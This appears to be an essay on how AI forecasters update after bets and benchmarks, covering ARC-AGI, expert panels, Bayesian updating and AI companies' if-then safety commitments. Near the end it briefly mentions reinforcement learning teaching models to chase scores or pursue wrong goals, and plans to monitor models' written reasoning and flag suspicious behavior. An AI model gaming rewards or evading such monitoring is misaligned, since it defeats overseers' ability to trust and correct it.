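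Alexander declared victory after three months, using pictures from a Google model. Readers objected, and a team of professional data labelers credited him with only one of the five images. The labelers tried newer systems in January 2024 and credited him with two; the llama, for example, still had no bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT produced all five on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

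Vitor lost the bet, but Alexander's first forecast was also wrong. Nobody confirmed a pass for almost three years, although Alexander thought a model might have managed three of the five in December 2024. The bet had a generous deadline and paid the same whether AI succeeded in September 2022 or in May 2025, so its outcome hid this error. Someone who wanted to know how fast AI would improve would learn more from the date of the pass than from who won.

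Alexander took the result as support for his view that understanding is just matching deeper and deeper patterns. He announced the result without quoting any reaction from Vitor, so it isn't clear whether Vitor's wider view changed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, had no part in the bet but replied in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won on the agreed terms but denied that this meant AI had mastered building wholes out of parts.

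Alexander supplied some evidence for Marcus's side. He asked ChatGPT for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key, and it still got some details wrong. Alexander thinks this resembles a person trying to hold too much in memory, while a critic can say the system never had the ability in general. Five descriptions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. To settle this, the two bettors would have needed to agree in 2022 on how much more complicated a picture AI should be able to draw if Vitor was wrong about world models.

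### A loser who moved

Losing a bet does sometimes change a forecaster's broader view. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI researcher, had together bet that AI progress would be slow. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them wrote that they were likely to lose partly because "my AI timelines were simply too long". The other reason given was that they hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. Extrapolating existing trends would have shown that they should expect to lose unless progress slowed a lot.

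A bettor who made only the second mistake could lose and keep the same timelines. This may be the main reason single bets reveal so little. The winner thinks the result refuted the loser's worldview, while the loser thinks the bet was a poor test of it.

### Asking the same people twice

The best evidence on whether groups are converging comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it surveys experts and the public every month about AI's abilities, adoption and effects, and is due to run for three years. For one early survey, the institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists responses from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers from policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

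Most surveys in the series cover new questions, but two included the same question about how important AI will be by 2040. Respondents answer on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is for the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for that of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 for that of a millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times, about nine months apart.

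| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gap between experts and public | 0.68 | 0.81 | +0.13 |

Superforecasters, experts and the public all now expect more from AI. If they had all raised their forecasts by the same amount, the gaps between them would not have changed. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, so the gap between those two groups roughly halved. The public hardly moved and ended up further from the experts.

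The superforecasters' larger move is what one would expect if they had been more surprised by recent progress, as the tournament's participants had reason to be. But the panel's members are not the people who took part in the tournament, and they hadn't said in 2025 what would raise their forecasts. They may have reacted to new models, to each other or to the general mood.

Individual forecasts moved more than the averages suggest, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one level. The most common answer among superforecasters changed from the technology of a decade to the technology of a century, which was already the most common answer among experts.

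On some questions about timing, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. The median superforecaster expects that by 2028 AI will have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert expects this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win Olympiad gold five years later than experts did. The comparison is loose, since many of the panel's experts are economists or policy researchers rather than people who build AI.

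Experts and superforecasters also give nearly the same dates for artificial general intelligence. The median forecast in both groups is an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100. If it does, experts expect it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. Strictly, these forecasts are for when most panelists will agree that it exists, not for when it arrives. The Institute has mishandled this distinction before, in a question about what panelists would later say, and corrected its launch report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after a blogger called titotal explained the error.

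Short summaries of the panel can mislead in other ways. The Institute had earlier surveyed superforecasters on when AI would beat them on a forecasting test, and described their answers as bullish. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that this description differed greatly from the full report.

Forecasters could still disagree about whether a technology of the epoch would be wonderful or fatal, because Silver's scale measures only how much AI will matter. Someone who moves from level 7 to level 9 might become more hopeful, more frightened or both.

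The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a later survey in which the panel did ask about harm. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They were slightly more worried on this question than experts, who gave 62%. The public gave 35%.

In the Institute's summary, the experts' median probability that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The pace of AI is therefore an important crux for experts. The summary doesn't give superforecasters' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether they would also move to 10%. Even if they agreed with the experts about timelines, they might still disagree about the risk. In the 2023 study, the sceptics gave powerful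 AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the worried group gave it 88%, yet their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100.

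## When is it reasonable to withhold a promised update?

Christiano named the exceptions to his promised update when he made the Olympiad bet, so nobody can accuse him of inventing them after he lost. Most people who want to update less than they promised think of a reason after they see the result, as Tetlock's experts did, but it may still be a good reason.

### The argument for keeping the promise

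Suppose the pilot bore is finished in 2030. Sam had promised to move from 10% to 50% but moves only to 30%. Ruth could object like this:

1. Sam said the tunnel would have a 50% chance of opening if the bore was finished.
2. Sam has learned that the bore is finished.
3. Sam has learned nothing else that bears on the tunnel.
4. So Sam should now give the tunnel a 50% chance.

The step to the conclusion is conditionalization, which philosophers often defend with a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone considers individually fair but that together lose money whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, David Lewis constructed the version for beliefs that change over time.

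Suppose Sam secretly plans from the start to move only to 30%. A bookmaker who knows this sells Sam two tickets. The first costs $50 and pays $100 if the tunnel opens, with a full refund if the bore isn't finished. The second costs $3.60 and pays $20 if the bore is finished, which Sam gives an 18% chance. Both prices are fair by Sam's own probabilities.

If the bore isn't finished, Sam gets the $50 back and loses $3.60. If it is, Sam collects $20 and sells the tunnel ticket back for $30, a fair price for someone whose probability is now 30%. Sam has paid $53.60 and received $50, so he again loses $3.60.

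But the bookmaker has to know Sam's plan in advance. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that nobody can guarantee a profit from a person who has no such plan. If Sam sincerely meant to move to 50% and had second thoughts in 2030, the bookmaker had no sure way to profit. The argument therefore shows that people shouldn't promise one number while planning another, but it doesn't rule out reconsidering.

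Van Fraassen also proposed a principle called reflection. If Sam supposes that Sam will later give the tunnel a 30% chance, then on that supposition Sam should give it 30% now. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this as treating your future self as an expert. A Dutch book supports reflection too, yet many philosophers reject the principle because of cases like these:

- Someone who had spaghetti last night is almost certain of it today. In a year they will have forgotten, and will say 10% because they eat spaghetti about one night in ten. That is no reason to doubt it now.
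- Someone has taken a drug that will make them believe, an hour from now, that they can fly.

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, concludes that rationality doesn't require following the reflection principle, though under suitable conditions it is irrational to actually change a belief in a way that violates it. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to critics whose examples mostly resembled the case of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would cloud his judgment.

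These cases help with Sam's broken promise because they show when to trust a later opinion over an earlier one. If Sam's estimate in 2030 is 30% because Sam has learned something since making the promise, the later opinion is probably better. If Sam has forgotten the original reasoning or grown fond of being known as a sceptic, the earlier opinion is better, and the written promise serves to hold Sam to it.

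### Learning more than the condition

Conditionalization depends on Ruth's third premise, but that premise is almost never true. By the time Sam hears that the bore is finished, Sam will also know who dug it and why.

Suppose a mining company might dig the bore to look for copper. The 90% and 10% that Ruth and Sam agreed on covered every way of finishing the bore, and they can be split up:

| Who finishes the bore | Chance if the tunnel will open | Chance if it won't | Likelihood ratio | Sam's new forecast |
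|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 86% | 8% | 10.75 | 54% |
| A mining company | 4% | 2% | 2 | 18% |
| Either | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |

If the mining company finishes the bore, Sam should move to 18%. This follows from what Sam believed all along, because the promised 50% was an average over the two routes.

The same average means that Sam should go slightly past 50% if the government finishes the bore, which Sam expects in 88% of the cases where anyone finishes it. People who update less than promised because the event happened in an unexpected way rarely mention that they should update slightly more than promised when it happens in the expected way. Someone who keeps finding reasons to update less, and never more, probably isn't looking for reasons to update more.

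A development can also satisfy the wording of a condition but not its intent. For example, the contractor might drill a hole only ten centimeters wide when the resolution criteria don't mention width. If Ruth and Sam had a bet, Sam should pay, since they bet on the wording. But Sam's forecast should depend on what happened, and a narrow hole is weak evidence of a coming tunnel. Conversely, if the crew finishes a proper bore one week after the deadline, Sam should move nearly all the way to 50%, even though the condition failed.

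Sometimes people think of a hypothesis that nobody had considered. Suppose that in 2029 an engineer finds a way to store energy as compressed air in undersea bores, and companies start digging them. The chance of a finished bore if no tunnel is coming might now be 45% instead of 10%, so the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 2. Conditionalization doesn't cover this case, because Sam never had a probability for the new hypothesis. Sam has to work out what the 10% should have been. This is legitimate even if the idea comes up only after the bore is finished, but then Sam will be tempted to pick whatever figure leaves the forecast unchanged. Someone who hasn't heard about the bore could estimate the figure instead.

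### Blaming the test

The second premise can also fail, because people may not have learned what they think they have. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics by itself. A prediction also depends on other assumptions, such as how the instruments work, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended this to beliefs in general, arguing that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs.

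Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, tried to say which of these repairs are respectable. He called a repair progressive if it predicts something new and the prediction comes true, and degenerating if it only explains away the failure. In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity.

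Both of Le Verrier's repairs were reasonable to propose, since each gave astronomers a place to look. Relying on the second stopped being reasonable as the searches failed.

AI companies make such repairs when a model does badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI was puzzled when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so poorly at simple puzzle games. The company blamed the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, and the score tripled. This repair was progressive because the explanation implied that better memory would raise the score, and it did.

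### Hofstadter and chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. He guessed not. A program might one day beat anyone, but it would be more than a chess program, and it might get bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. This amounts to a conditional forecast that if a machine could beat everyone at chess, it would be generally intelligent.

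IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It lost that match but won a rematch in May 1997. After the 1996 match, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, adds that he had once ranked chess with music and literature as a creative activity, but now put it below them because, in his view, they require a soul.

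This looks like changing the standard after it has been met. In the same story, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game go or filling in a tax form. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that Selmer Bringsjord proposed writing fiction as the true test. If people drop each test as soon as a machine passes it, they will never change their minds because a machine passed a test.

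The other reading is that Hofstadter learned chess was a poor test when he found out how Deep Blue won. According to *The Chess Master and the Computer* in The New York Review of Books, AI researchers had hoped for a machine that played with human creativity and intuition, but they got one that examined 200 million moves a second. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that Deep Blue couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?" It would have been absurd for Hofstadter to conclude that this machine was generally intelligent just to stay consistent with a guess from 1979.

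Still, people disagreed about what Deep Blue's way of winning meant. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He admitted that he was wrong and hadn't foreseen how much brute force would matter. But he noted that Deep Blue also discarded useless moves without examining them, much as people do, and he was willing to call that thinking.

### Chollet and ARC-AGI

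AI researcher François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. Its puzzles are meant to be easy for people. In early December 2024, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues wrote in *ARC Prize 2024* that the test "remains unbeaten". About two weeks later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

| Test | Early score | Later scores |
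|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% in 2024 | 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 3% in April 2025 | 54% in December 2025, 95.8% in November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Under 1% in March 2026 | 99.9% in September 2026, 100% in November 2026 |

Chollet had been a prominent critic of language models and had complained that OpenAI set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". But he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He expected it to score perhaps under 30% on the next test.

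The pattern repeated with ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out each game's rules and goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra's results as a major milestone but not AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived.

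Someone who suspects goalpost moving can point to the three cases in the table. In each, the organization presented a test as a measure of what AI lacked, AI passed it, and the organization planned a harder one.

Chollet's supporters can reply that a useful test has to be passable, and that passing it shows only that AI has the abilities the test measures. They can add that part of Astra's result came from the setup. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

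The setup is a weak excuse for withholding the update here, though. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the foundation warned with good reason against counting scores from custom harnesses as progress towards AGI. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a trial in which a model with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and zero on an unfamiliar one. But Astra's harness supplied memory, not strategies for particular games, and 62.7% with the standard harness was already a large rise from under 1% less than six months earlier.

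The early scores also made the gap look wider than it was. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model makes with the number made by the second-best of ten first-time human players and squares the ratio, so a model that takes ten times as many moves to solve a level scores 1%.

### Telling revision from evasion

An exception deserves more trust if the person stated it beforehand. Chollet had said many times before o3's result that passing ARC-AGI wouldn't amount to AGI. The joint article by the two sides of the *AI 2027* dispute also discounted benchmark scores in advance. Before the high scores on ARC-AGI-3, Lukas Donkers, one of its developers, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the benchmark wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident AGI hadn't arrived while the benchmark remained unsolved.

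Donkers's two statements are consistent, but anyone who accepts both should update at least somewhat when a model passes. Suppose someone gives a new model a 10% chance of being AGI and is sure that AGI would pass. If a model that isn't AGI has a 20% chance of passing, a pass should raise the 10% to 36%. If it has an 80% chance, a pass should raise the 10% only to 12%. Chollet agreed that the update should be upward. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he said at the launch that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. The exception would have been more useful if it had included a number.

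It also helps to ask whether the person would have raised the same objection if the result had gone the other way. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* treats Hofstadter's chess forecast as thoroughly disproved but argues that he was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won the 1996 match by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, which is the kind of abstraction Hofstadter's book is about. Davis adds that the essential point would stand even if a later program beat people anyway. But by conservation of expected evidence, if a win for Kasparov supported the point, a loss had to count against it at least a little.

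Chollet and Gary Marcus are open to a similar suspicion. Chollet attributed o3's success to a search through possible lines of reasoning, and he had earlier recommended a form of search as the best path to AGI. Marcus had campaigned for years for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it extraordinarily vindicating that Astra builds them. If o3 and Astra had failed, both men could have blamed the limits of language models. They can reply that they had publicly argued for these mechanisms, so a model that succeeded without them would have counted against their views. That reply is fair if somebody can check how the models work, but Chollet admitted that he could only speculate about how o3 did.

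Enthusiasts need the same check. OpenAI looked for a fault in the setup after a low score, and companies have less reason to look for one after a high score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing" in its figures for Astra. Benchmaxxing means rerunning tests with small changes in search of the best possible result, which makes a target score easier to reach.

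A good revision also makes a new prediction that could fail, as Lakatos wanted. Chollet's forecast that o3 would score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 qualifies. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports the outcome from April 2025. The test was imperfect because OpenAI had by then released a different version of o3, and the high-compute version mostly failed to respond or ran out of time. Chollet also said that a smart person would score over 95%, while ordinary people averaged 60%.

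Chollet took a larger risk with his general criterion that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which are hard for nearly everyone. These abilities may be important to measure, but if the next test consists only of things that ordinary people can't do either, it won't be evidence that his criterion is still unmet. A shortage of easier tasks that AI still fails would suggest that the criterion is close to being met.

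The last mark, becoming less confident in one's own judgment of tests, is the one people most often lack. Someone who decides that a test they agreed to was poor has also learned that they are a poor judge of tests. Suppose Hofstadter had been 90% confident in his sense of which tasks require general intelligence. A narrow program had perhaps a 5% chance of beating the world chess champion if that sense was reliable, and a 50% chance if it wasn't. Deep Blue's victory should then have cut his confidence to 47%. He could keep his opinion of Deep Blue, but he should have become much less sure that literature requires a soul.

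To his credit, Hofstadter openly said he had been wrong about chess, and he eventually changed his mind on the larger question. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* discusses a 2023 interview and notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. McDermott was quicker to admit a mistake. In 1996 he told his students that computers wouldn't challenge the best players for many years, and he opened *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), an article about the rematch, by saying he had been wrong.

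The equivalent for ARC Prize would be to publish its fourth test with an estimate of the probability that AI will pass it within a year. AI passed the third test in less than six months, so a low probability would need a good explanation.

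## Can people agree on action without agreeing on the forecast?

People can sometimes agree on promises about actions while their forecasts are still far apart. These promises are also easier to check than promises about beliefs. The owners of a dam can't easily pretend to have drained it, whereas Sam can claim to have updated a belief without having done so.

### A duty that applies only after a crack

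Suppose Ada and Ben's dam would cause $1 billion of damage if it failed. Draining the reservoir would cost $100 million and prevent the failure. Ada thinks the dam has a 20% chance of failing and wants to drain the reservoir now. Ben thinks the chance is 1% and refuses.

Ada and Ben could instead agree to drain the reservoir only if the engineers find a deep crack. In Case 1, both thought a cracked dam had a 30% chance of failing, but Ada put the chance that the dam was cracked at 66% and Ben put it at 1.7%.

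| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Drain now: cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Drain now: expected damage avoided | $200 million | $10 million |
| Drain only after a crack: expected cost | $66 million | $1.7 million |
| Drain only after a crack: expected damage avoided | $198 million | $5.1 million |

Ben and Ada are both better off by their own estimates. Ben expects to pay very little, because he thinks the duty will almost certainly never apply. Ada keeps nearly all the protection and no longer risks paying to drain a sound dam.

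Let p be the chance of a crack, q the chance that a cracked dam fails, D the damage and K the cost of draining. The agreement is worth

p × (q × D − K).

This is positive whenever q is greater than K / D, however small p is. Here K / D is 10%, so Ada and Ben only need to agree that a cracked dam would have more than a 10% chance of failing, even if they disagree about whether the dam will crack.

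People do need to agree that the action would be worth taking if the evidence appeared. In Case 2, Ben gave a cracked dam a 4.2% chance of failing, so he would think draining it a waste of money. A sceptic who shared that view and gave the crack only a 0.5% chance of appearing might still sign to end the argument, at an expected loss of about $300,000. But if the crack appeared, the sceptic would face a $100 million bill for something they never thought worth doing, and would have a strong reason to try to get out of the agreement.

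The agreement also fails if the warning comes too late. Draining a large reservoir takes time, and if four fifths of failures would happen before it was empty, draining after a crack would reduce the 30% risk by only 6 percentage points. That is too little to justify the cost, so Ada would again want to drain the reservoir now and Ben would again refuse.

Preparations cause a similar problem. Suppose the owners would have to build a bigger outlet before the inspection, for $20 million. The agreement is worth only $3.4 million to Ben, so he won't pay half the cost, $10 million. The outlet costs the same whether or not there is a crack, so his doubts about the crack don't reduce that amount. The agreement is worth $132 million to Ada, so it would make sense for her to pay for the outlet alone.

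### Different reasons for the same rule

In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. He was writing mainly about judges, who often agree on how to decide a case without sharing a theory of law. People can likewise support protecting endangered species because they think humans owe something to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might contain a medicine. The two sides of the *AI 2027* dispute similarly endorsed transparency and outside audits for AI companies despite expecting very different futures.

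Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people agree on a general principle but not on what it requires. Nearly everyone accepts that companies should take more care with more dangerous AI, but people still have to decide which AI is dangerous and how much care is enough.

### Thresholds for AI

The main example in Holden Karnofsky's 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments is an AI model that could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model would have to keep users from getting this help and thieves from copying the model, or delay the model. A developer that thought such models were decades away could still promise this, because it wouldn't expect to have to act on the promise soon.

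Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" threshold for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" threshold for abilities that could open up new ones.

In announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had planned to add safeguards when a model reached a threshold, and hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too.

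Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, though it had not firmly established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. The safeguards included software that blocks dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

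Anthropic had in effect followed a stricter rule than Ada and Ben's. The equivalent for them would be to drain the reservoir unless the engineers can rule out a crack. This rule protects people from bad tests, but it can be much more expensive for a sceptic. If Ben thinks there is a 30% chance that the engineers' scan will be too blurry to rule out a crack, he expects to pay at least $30 million to avoid at most $10 million of damage. Anthropic could take its precaution because the safeguards didn't burden the company too much. But it found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act, and the hoped-for agreement about risk mostly didn't appear.

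### Who can rewrite the rule?

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. Under the previous version, the only insiders it didn't have to guard against were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. The new version excluded more kinds of insider, according to Anthropic's list of updates.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under Version 3.0, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as good, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral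 commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

Kaplan's reason affects how much good the promise would do, as well as how hard it is to keep. Suppose a second cracked dam, with a different owner, stands above the same town. Draining only one would prevent much less of the damage. Anthropic goes further and argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also had competitors in 2023, but it hoped then that governments and other companies would join in before the most expensive safeguards became necessary.

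In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on and made later agreements harder. He reports that Karnofsky supported the change and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. In a second post, Zvi calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions.

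Companies need to revise their rules sometimes. Anthropic wrote its first policy for chatbots, and its models now write and run code and use computers on their own. A rule that nobody could change would keep companies using old tests and safeguards against the wrong dangers. But the company paying for a safeguard shouldn't decide alone whether to drop it. Kahneman's rules for rival scientists gave an arbiter control of the data for much the same reason. A company could also agree to apply any weaker requirement only to models it hadn't started training, so that it couldn't loosen a rule just as a model was about to trigger it.

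Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests that third parties should govern all the leading developers and judge their safety arguments. Anthropic also keeps some commitments that apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These are if-then commitments too, but the trigger is what competitors do, so if every company waits for the others, none will start. The companies would need a common starting date and some way to check on each other.

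### A threshold met by forecast

A rule that requires proof of danger rewards waiting, because tests take time and a company can always ask for another one. Anthropic tried to avoid this in its threshold for AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of that doubling. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) by 9, a year at the doubled pace would multiply it by 81.

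*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what happened as Anthropic approached that doubling. In August the company reported that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than 2. METR, which read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

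*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that the benchmark scores behind METR's November finding gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

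On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it said in a stock market filing that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the filing wasn't about that model alone.

Anthropic had a good reason to count expectations. Benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced the models, and the company admitted that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. But using a forecast as the trigger gives up much of the appeal of if-then commitments. Ben could sign the agreement about the dam because engineers would look for a crack. If the duty applied whenever Ada expected a crack, it would apply today, since Ada already gives the crack a 66% chance.

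Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast either. The company redacted its predictions for future models from METR's public findings, and the filing doesn't identify the models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them.

Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to pause. Its own plans include ambitious security research, alignment assessments and detailed records of AI development that AI would check for security threats and suspicious behavior. It recommends tougher measures for the industry, including protection against theft by the strongest plausible attackers, but doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't. In the November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised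 a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety measures.

OpenAI has also moved some of its checks earlier. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the older frameworks focused on releasing finished models and paid less attention to the dangers of developing them. According to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that it can proceed safely, before major reinforcement learning runs (training that rewards a model for successful attempts). It does this when it expects a run to make a model significantly more capable. That expectation is also a forecast, but the run is about to start, so the company will soon find out whether it was right.

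### What should a shared limit measure?

In late 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that companies shouldn't let AI improve itself without human oversight, but they disagreed about what should trigger a limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this by proposing to restrict how far AI may exceed human abilities, with limits that could rise as safeguards improve (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

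Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and lower is better. Companies usually report its logarithm, called pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A loss of 0.69, in natural logarithms, means the model's average uncertainty is about that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

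On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning.

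Pachocki prefers perplexity because it has remained useful for years, while AI has outgrown one benchmark after another. In his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls perplexity an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. The table shows figures from the reply, as given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

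| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss alone would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he also worries companies could use the time spent waiting at the limit to find better training methods.

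Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. For example, a company could stay within the limit by reporting its loss on text that is harder to predict. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so other companies can't simply repeat the test.

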